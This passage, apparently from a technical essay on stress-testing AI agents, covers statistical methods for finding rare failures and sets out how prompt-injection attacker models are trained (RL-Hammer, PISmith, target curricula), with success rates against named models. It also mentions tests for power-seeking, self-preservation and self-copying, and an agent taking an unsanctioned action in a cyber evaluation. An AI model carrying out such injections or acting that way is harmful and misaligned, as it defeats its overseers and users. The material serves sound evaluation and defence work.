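A score can also lead the search to states from which failure is impossible. Suppose the score is the number of commands the agent has run on the protected records. A careful agent that lists the folder, checks who owns it and makes it read-only scores 3, although it can no longer delete anything. A careless agent that has listed the folder and is about to delete it scores 1. If 15% of runs are careful in this way and the search continues only the top-scoring 10%, the records are already safe in every run it continues.

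In other cases the failure remains possible but becomes much less likely. Breitung describes a system with two independent random quantities, x and y, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system fails if x exceeds 4 or y exceeds 5, and failure through x is about 110 times as likely. The score is a safety margin that falls to 0 at the failure. It falls quickly and then slowly as y rises, but slowly and then quickly as x rises. The margin therefore drops to 0.3 when y reaches 2, which happens in about one trial in 44, or when x reaches 3.7, which happens in about one in 9,300.

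Subset simulation keeps the trials with the smallest margins, and nearly all of those have a high y. They are still three standard deviations from failure, whereas a trial with x = 3.7 is very close to it. Within two levels, the search has usually dropped the trials that were approaching failure through x, and it then moves towards y = 5.

*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) repeated this example 10,000 times. It also tested a remedy that divides the possible inputs into two regions, each with its own levels, so that neither region can crowd out the other. The true probability is about 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. The last column gives the typical error of a single estimate, as a factor.

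| Method, 500 trials per level | Average estimate | Relative error | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subset simulation | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 290% | 78 |
| Two regions, one for each route | 3.61 × 10⁻⁵ | 133% | 3 |
| Two regions, y below or above 0 | 3.74 × 10⁻⁵ | 213% | 3 |
| Two regions, x below or above 0 | 3.51 × 10⁻⁵ | 296% | 76 |

The ordinary method's estimates are correct on average, but almost every individual estimate is badly wrong. Each estimate took about 4,500 trials. Plain sampling with that many trials would have a relative error of about 263%, so the misleading score cancelled the whole benefit of splitting. With plain sampling, the weakness would also be obvious, because it would find no failures 87% of the time. A subset simulation that has followed the wrong route instead returns a small, plausible number.

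Separate regions helped only when one region contained much of the x route and little of the y route. When the border ran between low and high x, the whole x route shared a region with half of the y route, and the search again favored the y route. The tester therefore needs some idea of where the routes are, which is what a black-box search is supposed to find out. Using eight times as many trials per level reduced the ordinary method's typical error from a factor of 78 to a factor of about 5.

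Breitung also compares two scores for the same failure. The system fails if u₁ exceeds 5 or u₂ falls below −4, and the score is the smaller of the two safety margins. When each margin is the distance to its threshold, subset simulation gives the correct probability, about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. Breitung then replaces the margin for u₂ with an S-shaped function that reaches zero at the same point, and reports an estimate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

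The formula as printed shouldn't have this effect. The S-shaped margin for u₂ never exceeds 0.5, while the margin for u₁ is usually around 5. The u₂ margin is therefore almost always the smaller one, and the search should move in the right direction. If the u₂ margin started near 5 instead, the problem would occur, because that margin would hardly change until u₂ was close to −4, while the u₁ margin fell steadily.

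Rescaling a whole score doesn't affect splitting, which uses only the order of the runs, but rescaling one part of a combined score can change that order. In *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, Yang, Cao and colleagues note that engineers can write such margins in linear, exponential or scaled forms. An agent tester can run into this scaling problem by scoring each run as the higher of a step count from 0 to 3 and a judge's rating from 0 to 100. Once the rating passes 3, the step count has no influence.

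### Ignoring the goal

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The conventional search gave a network a higher score the closer the robot finished to the goal. The harder of two mazes had dead ends close to the goal, and the way out of them led through places with much lower scores.

Lehman and Stanley compared this score with random selection and with *novelty search*, which ignores the goal. Novelty search scores each robot by the average distance from where it stopped to the nearest stopping points of other robots in the search. Each search could test up to 250,000 networks.

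| Search | Easier maze, solved | Harder maze, solved |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

In the harder maze, selecting by distance to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. The same score worked in the easier maze, though it took about three times as many tests as novelty search. A tester therefore can't assume that a score that worked for one failure will work for a harder one. Random selection is a useful baseline because a score that can't beat it isn't guiding the search.

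Novelty search can also fail when there are unlimited ways to be novel. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from a maze, robots could wander into endless empty space, where every new place counted as novel. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five of 100 attempts, and a search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in two. Similarly, an agent can always phrase a refusal differently, so a search for new wording could go on forever without finding new behaviour. Comparing which tools the agent called and which files it changed would instead limit the search to differences in what the agent did.

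The tester must also choose what counts as a different behaviour, and can choose badly. If the tester of the file store records only the folders that the agent opened, a script deletion looks the same as a harmless run. Novelty search can help find failures but not estimate their probability.

A tester can also respond to a dead end by restarting the search. With a success rate of 3 in 40, a tester would need about 30 independent searches, or up to 7.5 million tests, for a 90% chance of solving the harder maze. Novelty search needed about 35,000 tests on average when it succeeded. Restarts help more if chance decides early which way a search goes, and are useless if the score sends every search the same way.

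A tester can also pursue several scores at once, in the hope that a search stuck on one can still improve on another. Lehman and Stanley review successful uses of this idea, but point out that extra objectives sometimes make a problem harder. They also caution that methods that keep a search diverse by making similar candidates compete with each other can fail if dead ends are widespread and the score still determines which candidates win.

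### Flat stretches and ties

A score that doesn't change gives the search no direction. In search-based software testing, which looks automatically for inputs that reach a particular piece of code, this is called the *flag problem*. Suppose a program crashes if an input x equals 4,242. If the code compares x with 4,242 at the point of the crash, the search can use the difference between them as its score and try to reduce it to zero. But suppose the code stores the result of the comparison in a yes-or-no variable, called a flag, and later checks only the flag. Every other value of x then gets the same score, so the search has to guess, and a random 32-bit number would be right about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

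The usual remedy is to guide the search with the values that determine the flag. For the search only, the tester rewrites the program so that the final check uses the original comparison, then confirms any crash on the unmodified program. If a loop sets the flag to "no" as soon as one of a hundred values is wrong, the tester can count how many of the hundred are right. An agent's environment may contain similar flags. For example, a permission filter may calculate a risk score but return only "allow" or "block". A tester who controls the filter can record the score.

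When runs have tied scores, a search that discards some and copies the rest loses variety without getting any closer to the failure. If it keeps ten of 100 tied runs at random and copies each one ten times, all 100 new runs descend from ten of the original runs. After another such round, they descend from about seven. By the time the scores start to differ, the promising runs may be gone. In one example by Bréhier and colleagues, all 20 final trials descended from only two of the original ones. A tester can detect this loss by recording each run's ancestors.

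Ties also make a splitting estimate too low if the program counts rounds that make no progress. Bréhier and colleagues estimated a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 100 trials per repetition, replacing the lowest-scoring trial in each round. If several trials share the lowest score, the correct program replaces them all and adjusts the estimate for the number replaced. A version that replaced only one averaged 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about 86 times too low.

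The same mistake halved the estimate for a more common event, with a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. Running more repetitions doesn't remove this bias. It disappears as the simulated time steps get smaller and ties become rare, but a score such as an agent's step count will always produce ties. The tester can check the program on an event common enough to count directly, but an error that is small for that event can be much larger for rarer ones.

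### Mistakes that score well

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 runs of the original file-store agent, one of which deletes the records. The judge flags 90% of real deletions and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. On average, it flags about 101 runs, of which only 0.9 contain a deletion. A tester who counted every flag as a deletion would therefore overestimate the failure probability about a hundredfold.

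Subtracting the expected 100 false alarms from the number of flagged runs can't reliably show whether one real failure occurred, because the number of false alarms varies by about 10 from one set of 10,000 runs to the next. For half the flagged runs to be real failures, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be about 9 in 100,000.

A search makes this worse because it selects whatever the judge scores highly, including the judge's mistakes. Suppose one instruction in 1,000 makes the agent quote a delete command while explaining why it won't run it, and the judge always wrongly scores this as a deletion. Suppose also that one instruction in 100,000 makes the agent actually delete the records every time. A search that samples instructions and keeps those with the top score will find about 100 harmless instructions for each dangerous one. It will then vary the harmless ones, and most of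 the variations will also be scored as deletions.

The judge's 1% false-alarm rate was measured on ordinary runs, so it is a poor guide to how many of these reported failures are real. The search has moved to a kind of run that was rare in the original sample and that the judge nearly always gets wrong. More searching can therefore raise the number of reported failures without finding any real ones.

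A judge's errors do more harm when its scores also define what counts as a failure. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen and colleagues use a judge to compare attacks, but a program checks whether the agent made the planted tool call. The judge's errors can therefore waste attempts but can't inflate the success rate. STELLAR defines failures using the same judge scores that guide its search, so errors in those scores can inflate its failure count. Brown and colleagues used a second model to filter the search results, and it rejected 40% to 70% of the questions, which suggests how many invalid ones can build up without a filter.

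For the file store, the tester only needs to apply the failure test to every run that the judge flags, ideally during the search, by checking the log for a deletion. If the judge reports a deletion that the log doesn't contain, the program can lower that run's score and stop building on it. It should penalize only these falsely reported deletions, since the search needs to build on runs that came close without deleting anything.

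Some failures, such as harmful advice, have no log to check, so the flagged cases can be reviewed by people or by a different judge that had no part in the search. If a second judge had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would reduce the false alarms in the 10,000 ordinary runs from 100 to one, and about 45% of the runs flagged by both would be real failures. But if the second judge also flagged half of the first judge's false alarms, about 50 would remain, and only 1.6% of the runs flagged by both would be real failures. Judges built on similar models may well share mistakes, so the tester should have people review at least a sample of the cases flagged by both. Asking the same judge again removes only the errors that vary between readings.

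### Winners that were lucky

The highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, as in the earlier example of 20 rewordings that made no real difference. Luck can mislead a search even when some instructions really are more dangerous than others.

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 instructions once each, and a judge's ratings average 50. The instructions' true averages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, and chance adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each rating. The top rating will then be about 86, but the instruction that earned it will have a true average of only about 57, so only about a fifth of its apparent lead over the overall average is real. The best of the 1,000 instructions probably has a true average of about 66, and the search has passed it over.

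The tester can correct for this by rerunning the winners with fresh randomness and using only the new scores. Running each of the top 20 instructions 25 more times takes 500 runs and reduces the noise in each average from 10 to 2. Including the original ratings would reintroduce some of the luck, because the 20 were chosen for those ratings. For the same reason, a published score or success rate for the best attack should come from runs that were not used to select it.

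Noise affects the three aims of a stress test differently. If one of the 1,000 instructions leads to a deletion, the tester has found a real failure, even if by luck, but hasn't shown that this instruction is especially dangerous. Even if every instruction has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a deletion, the chance of at least one deletion in 1,000 runs is 9.5%. If the tester reruns that instruction 100 times and sees no further deletions, its failure probability is below about 3%, and the instruction may have had nothing to do with the failure. Testers can use reruns, like Anthropic's replays of the GitHub incident, to distinguish a lucky find from a starting point that usually leads to the failure.

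### Checks to run alongside a search

No single check catches all these problems. The table shows what four checks would add to a test of the file-store agent with the clean-up script.

| Check | In the file store | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Some plain sampling | 10,000 runs have a 95% chance of including a script deletion | Routes much rarer than 3 in 10,000 |
| Repeated searches, with all results reported | Estimates of 1, 1, 11 and 1 per 10,000 reveal a problem | Routes that no repetition happens to find |
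| A second score with different blind spots | The number of files a command could delete rates the script highly | Routes that both scores rate low |
| The failure test on every reported case | The log exposes runs that only looked like deletions | Failures that the search never reported |

Plain sampling is the only one of these that doesn't depend on a score. A single script deletion is enough to reveal the missing route, because the log will show that the agent never opened the folder. Comparing the number of failures with the splitting estimate gives weaker evidence. If the estimate is 1 in 10,000 and the true probability is 4 in 10,000, there is a 57% chance that 10,000 plain runs will contain four or more deletions. If the estimate were right, that would happen only 2% of the time. Testers should therefore read the failures as well as count them. The first stage of splitting already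 supplies some of the plain runs, if the tester lets the runs in which the agent doesn't open the folder finish and applies the failure test to them.

The spread across repeated searches is more informative if the tester reports every result. The four estimates in the table average 3.5, but the average alone doesn't show that one repetition supplies almost 80% of it. When a few repetitions dominate the average, the tester needs to run more. A failure that appears in only one repetition is worth examining closely, since it may belong to a route that searches guided by the score usually miss.

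Three repetitions of splitting with each of two scores, at 3,000 runs per repetition, plus 10,000 plain runs, come to 28,000 runs. If the tester used all 28,000 for plain sampling, they would expect about 11 deletions and a relative error of 30%, without needing a score. Plain sampling would be the simpler choice for a failure as common as 4 in 10,000.

Splitting becomes worthwhile for much rarer failures, but plain runs are then less likely to reveal a route that both scores miss. Suppose splitting puts the failure probability at 1 in a million. A missed route could be 100 times as likely, at 1 in 10,000, and still have a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 plain runs.

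## Getting a graded signal from yes-or-no verdicts

Step counts and judge scores measure something other than the failure itself, so a step count can miss a route to the failure and a judge can rate a harmless run as dangerous. A tester can avoid this by keeping the failure test and applying it to many runs or to a weaker agent. The test returns only 1 or 0 for a single run of the file-store agent, but many runs with the same instruction give a failure rate. With a weaker agent, the test returns "yes" often enough for the tester to learn from the results.

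### Running the same scenario again

If one instruction leads to a deletion in 12 of 50 runs and another in 1 of 50, the first is almost certainly more dangerous. The failure rate is a graded score that requires no theory about what causes the failure. It estimates the probability, at the start of a run with that instruction, that the run will eventually fail, so apart from noise, a higher score always means a higher chance of failure.

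Even with repeated runs, most scenarios will score 0 if the failure is rare. In 50 runs, a scenario that fails 1 time in 100 has a 39% chance of failing at least once, and a scenario that fails 1 time in 10,000 has only a 0.5% chance. To tell a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 from a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 40,000 runs of each scenario, at which point the difference is twice its standard error.

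Repetition also doesn't speed up the search for a first failure. Suppose that one instruction in 1,000 makes the agent delete the records in 10% of runs, and the others never do. A tester who runs each instruction once will need about 10,000 runs on average to see a deletion. A tester who runs each one 50 times will almost certainly recognise the dangerous instruction, but will need about 50,000 runs on average to reach it. It is better to run many instructions once and repeat the ones that have failed.

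### Deciding what to run again

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) automates this choice with *Thompson sampling*, a method from the 1930s for dividing trials among options of unknown value. For each scenario, the program keeps a probability distribution over its possible failure rates. After f failures in n runs, the mean of that distribution is (1 + f)/(2 + n), so it is 0.5 for an untried scenario and 0.14 for one that has passed five times. Before each run, the program draws one rate at random from every scenario's distribution, multiplies it by an impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. Untried scenarios have wide distributions, so the program sometimes draws a high rate for one and runs it.

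The impact score runs from 1, for a task that only looks up information, to 5, for a task that requires an irreversible action. A second version of the program also predicts the failure rates of untried scenarios from features such as whether the task involves a payment.

The test replayed 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks. The table shows the impact-weighted total of the failures each method found, as a share of the total that a perfect choice of runs would have found.

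| Method | 50 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate times impact | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

With 50 runs, the full method found 3.5 times as much impact-weighted failure as equal allocation. Much of that gap comes from the weighting. The paper's cost figures imply that the method found only about twice as many failures (44 against 22), but they were mostly the ones with the highest impact. A simple rule that multiplies the observed failure rate by the impact did nearly as well at 50 runs. Thompson sampling clearly beat that rule only at 300 and 500 runs. By 700 runs, the adaptive methods had used most of the recorded data, so they had to converge.

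The experiment doesn't test rare failures, although Maji and Ghose Chowdhury present the method as a way to find them. About 42% of the runs failed under equal allocation, and 46 of the 70 scenarios failed at least once. If every scenario had failed in 1 of 10,000 runs on average, there would have been an 8% chance of seeing any failure in all 824 runs. Until one occurred, the program's only data would have been which scenarios had passed.

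The method is also meant for finding failures, not estimating how often they occur. About 87% of the 50 runs it chose ended in failure, twice the rate under equal allocation. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury add that a scenario with few runs and no failures counts as unexamined rather than safe.

### Calculating a probability instead of counting

A tester who can see a model's token probabilities can supply a rare output and calculate how likely the model is to write it, without waiting for it to appear. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to score every prompt, even when none has produced the failure. The score is the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to the prompt shows the behaviour.

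They then use the highest scores in a small test to predict the highest scores in a much larger one. If p is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, they assume that −log₁₀ p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the best prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the best in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives 2.67 for the best prompt in 10,000, a probability of about 0.2%, and 1.78 for the best in 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%. In practice, they fit this relationship to the ten highest scores.

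Statistical theory gives some support for this. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. The relationship above holds approximately for one of these, the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues compared the forecasts with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores after the same transformation.

Their main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. Using 100 to 1,000 of these prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four versions of Anthropic's Claude models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for the simpler method. The simpler method's forecasts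 were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method, and an underestimate gives false reassurance.

Testers can also use the scores to estimate the total risk. If n prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure when each runs once is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 prompts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, this is 63%. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20.

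A second experiment used system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had pushed that probability above 0.5. The questions were multiple choice with only two answers, and Jones and colleagues caution that the model might behave differently in open-ended tasks.

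### Which output to calculate

A model can be far less likely to produce one particular wording than to show the behaviour in any form. For an agent, the tester also has to choose an output that counts as the failure. A model's probability of agreeing to an instruction is easy to calculate, but Chen and colleagues point out that a higher probability of compliance doesn't imply that the model will make the right tool call.

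Jones and colleagues therefore repeated part of their test on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counting those that contained a key term. This needs only ordinary access to the model, but takes at least a million responses. The forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.17, and in three quarters of cases they correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50%. With 100 responses per prompt, a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a key term scores 0 in 99% of cases. Counting responses therefore works only if some prompts already fail fairly often, while calculating the probabilities works from much smaller values.

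A tester with token probabilities can improve on a single output by combining many. Let q be any distribution that produces only failing outputs. Then

P(failure) ≥ exp(average of [log p(y) − log q(y)]),

where p(y) is the target's probability of output y, and the average is over outputs drawn from q. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. In the earlier example of a thousand justifications for deleting the records, each with a probability of 10⁻⁷, one wording gives a lower bound of 10⁻⁷. If q draws all thousand equally often, the bound is 10⁻⁷ × 1,000 = 10⁻⁴, which leaves out only the clean-up command.

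In 2025 the AI research organisation Transluce introduced *propensity bounds*, lower bounds on a rare behaviour's probability that serve as the reward for an investigator model. This reward can rise from one prompt to the next long before the behaviour appears in ordinary samples. A high bound can't be a false alarm if every output it counts is a real failure. A low bound may mean that the behaviour is rare, or that q, the distribution of outputs used to compute the bound, doesn't contain the wordings the target would use. A search that follows the bound will therefore neglect failures that q leaves out.

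### What the extrapolation assumes

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on sets of prompts up to 1,000 times larger than the ones they started from, all drawn from the same distribution. The forecasts can't account for a route that no prompt in the small test triggers. If one prompt in 50,000 sends the file-store agent to the clean-up script, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 2% chance of including such a prompt, and the ten highest scores will normally all come from the folder route.

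The forecasts can also help plan a search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a model that is cheap to run or fewer from a better one. The forecasts led to the right choice in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often right. Where the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the choice was right 79% of the time.

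### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

The backward algorithm makes a search easier by starting near the end of a known failure. Another way is to learn from weaker versions of the agent. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) train a *failure predictor* on data from earlier stages of the agent's training. The predictor estimates the chance that an agent fails from a given starting situation. The earlier versions failed much more often, and the developer already has the data from their runs.

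Suppose the chance of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g depends on the situation x and h depends on the version of the agent, θ. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the same number of runs contains 1,000 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the final version, but that error multiplies every score by the same number, so it doesn't change the order of the situations or the ratios between their scores.

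To find a failure, the program draws many situations from the reference distribution and runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure probability, it accepts each situation with a chance equal to the square root of its predicted risk and reweights the results. A situation that is 100 times as likely to fail gets ten times as many runs, relative to how often it normally occurs. The program uses the square root because the tester controls only the start of the run. Whether a risky situation ends in failure still depends on the agent's later randomness, and running only the riskiest situations would make the rest too uncertain.

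The tests used a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the numbers of runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
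| Runs to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median reduction | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Runs to estimate the probability, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the probability, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14-fold | 34-fold |

Finding a failure, including the time to train the predictor, was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid. The gains for estimation were much smaller because an estimate has to cover all the important kinds of failure.

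Uesato and colleagues take the accurate estimates as evidence that the predictor covered all the failures, since badly undersampling some of them would have made the variance very large. The check against millions of plain runs makes a large omission unlikely. But an estimate that always missed a third of the failure probability could still be within a factor of three of the truth, so the test in the table can't rule out a smaller omission.

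Replaying the exact situations in which earlier versions had failed often took fewer runs to find a failure than plain sampling on the humanoid, but it found none for one of the five agents, although failures existed. That agent had learned to handle those particular situations without becoming safe in general. In driving, fewer than 20 of the old failures belonged to the reference distribution, and the final agent passed all of them. The predictor did better because it could recognise new situations that resembled old failures.

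### The cold start in prompt-injection tests

Testers of language-model agents have used weaker targets to solve a similar problem in prompt injection. Like Chen and colleagues, they train a small *attacker* model that learns by comparing the attempts in a group. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

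If each attempt succeeds with probability s, a group of 16 attempts has about a 28% chance of containing at least one success when s is 2%, but only a 0.16% chance when s is 1 in 10,000. The attacker learns nothing from the other groups. Testers call it a *cold start* when even a long training run contains no successes.

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) add a weaker target to the training. Their method, RL-Hammer, tries every attempt on both an easy model and a robust one, and bases the reward on how many of them fail. This turns two yes-or-no verdicts into a graded score, with partial credit for an attempt that works only on the easy model. An attacker trained only on the easy model, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded in 0% of 100 test cases against GPT-4o, compared with 98% for one trained on both models.

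The test cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent has only two tools. On AgentDojo, where the agent has all the tools in the environment, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o. The paper says the method had a success rate of at least 80% against every target on InjecAgent, but its results show 72% for GPT-5 and 77% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the attacker for producing text in the correct format, whether or not the attack worked. The attacker quickly learned the format and neglected the attack. An easy partial reward can therefore end a cold start without bringing the search closer to the failure.

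*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single target and aims to make better use of rare successes. Training normally makes an attacker's attempts more alike, which is harmful if the attacker has barely found anything that works. The method encourages variety while successes are scarce and gives each success extra weight. Against an 8-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, the average success rate per attempt over 13 benchmarks was 87%. Without the extra weight, the rate was 57%. Without the encouragement of variety, it was 9%, close to the 5% with neither, since extra weight on successes does little if the attacker stops exploring before it finds them. RL-Hammer reached 48%.

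Comparisons like this depend on how much training each method gets. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, first gave RL-Hammer and PISmith the same number of attempts as its own attack, then retrained both on their full published schedules. Both improved against nearly every defence, though AutoDojo's attack remained the strongest against eight of them. But more training helps only if some attempts succeed, and neither of PISmith's two changes can produce a first success.

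### A sequence of targets

In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6 Terra. Attackers trained directly against either model with PISmith or RL-Hammer had a success rate of 0%. Their remedy was a *curriculum*, a sequence of increasingly robust targets in which each stage starts with the attacker from the previous one. They kept the tasks and the training method, PISmith, the same.

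The results come from AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 test cases in shopping, software development and daily life. In the last column, a case counts as a success if any of ten attempts works.

| Training sequence | Tested on | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% | 0% |
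| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The choice of intermediate target mattered more than whether there was one. Before each stage, Yin and colleagues check whether the current attacker ever succeeds against the next target. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. After training on Luna as well, it succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, which was enough for the final stage to raise the success rate to 45%.

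The successful 1.9% of attempts were unevenly spread across tasks. If every task had the same 1.9% chance of success, ten attempts would have succeeded at least once on about 17% of the tasks, but they did so on only 6.1%. Training could therefore start from a small number of vulnerable tasks and apply what was learned there to others.

Yin and colleagues note that 0 successes in 1,800 attempts doesn't mean success was impossible. At 95% confidence, the chance per attempt could have been as high as about 1 in 600. They say the direct step from GPT-5-nano to Terra never had a signal to start from, but the success rate on the same group of tasks rose from 0 in 1,800 to 1.2% during that stage. Training probably produced a few successes but little improvement from them. A zero in the check predicts slow progress, and a small nonzero rate makes a stage worth trying, but with only one example of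 each sequence, we can't tell how high the rate must be.

### Do weaker targets fail in the same ways?

All these methods assume that the failures of a weaker target resemble those of the one under test. The attacks that Wen and colleagues trained on one model and tried on another show how unreliable this is:

| Trained against | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 99% |
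| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | 36% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% |

Attacks that work on a smaller model may not work on a larger one from the same family. Attacks on the smaller Meta-SecAlign model nearly always worked on the larger (both are versions of Llama with the same defence), but attacks on GPT-5-mini never worked on GPT-5. A stronger model can also fail on attacks that a weaker one resists. Attacks on Claude 4 Sonnet rarely worked on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although 83% of the attacks trained against Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded.

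There is also contrary evidence. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained in stages up to Terra worked on six other models without further training, with success rates over ten attempts from 22% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95% for a DeepSeek model. Its success rate was 7% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in Terra's family. The difference may come from what the attacker has to learn to get past each target. In the one case they examined in detail, the attacker from the GPT-4o-mini stage relied on an approach that robust models are trained to reject, and the attackers from later stages no longer used it.

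Success on easier tasks also may not carry over to harder ones. PISmith succeeded in 95% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent but in only 24% on AgentDojo, where the agent's tasks are longer. For AgentDojo, the attacker had trained only on office tasks. Adding software-development tasks from AgentDyn to the training raised the rate to 52%, so part of the shortfall came from narrow training rather than the target's robustness.

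A stronger agent can also fail in a way that related weaker agents never did. Suppose earlier versions of the file-store agent deleted records only through the protected folder, while the new version can also delete them with the clean-up script. Of all instructions, 1% can lead to a deletion through the folder and do so 1% of the time, while another 1% can lead to a deletion through the script and do so 3% of the time. The new version's failure probability is therefore 4 in 10,000, and the script accounts for three quarters of it.

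A predictor trained on the earlier versions recognises only the folder instructions. Suppose the tester accepts half of those and 1% of all others. Out of 1,000 runs, about 336 use folder instructions and only seven use script instructions. The expected number of script deletions is 0.2, compared with 0.3 in 1,000 plain runs. 82% of such tests contain no script deletions, and their estimates average 1 in 10,000. The folder route produces about three deletions, which is enough for a tester who only wants to find a failure, but the tester will probably miss the new script route.

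A partial mismatch is harder to notice than a complete one, because the search still finds some failures and so appears to work. When no failures carry over from the weaker target, the search finds none and the tester knows that it isn't working.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. They suggest running plain sampling alongside it, which at most doubles the amount of testing, and using the plain sampling estimate if it finds several failures. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that gives higher risk scores to situations unlike any in its training data. In the file store, such a predictor would help if the script instructions look unusual, but not if they resemble instructions that earlier versions handled safely.

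Some failures may have no weaker version for a predictor to learn from. In AISI's cyber evaluation, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action, so a predictor trained on their runs would have had no example of what Mythos 5 did.
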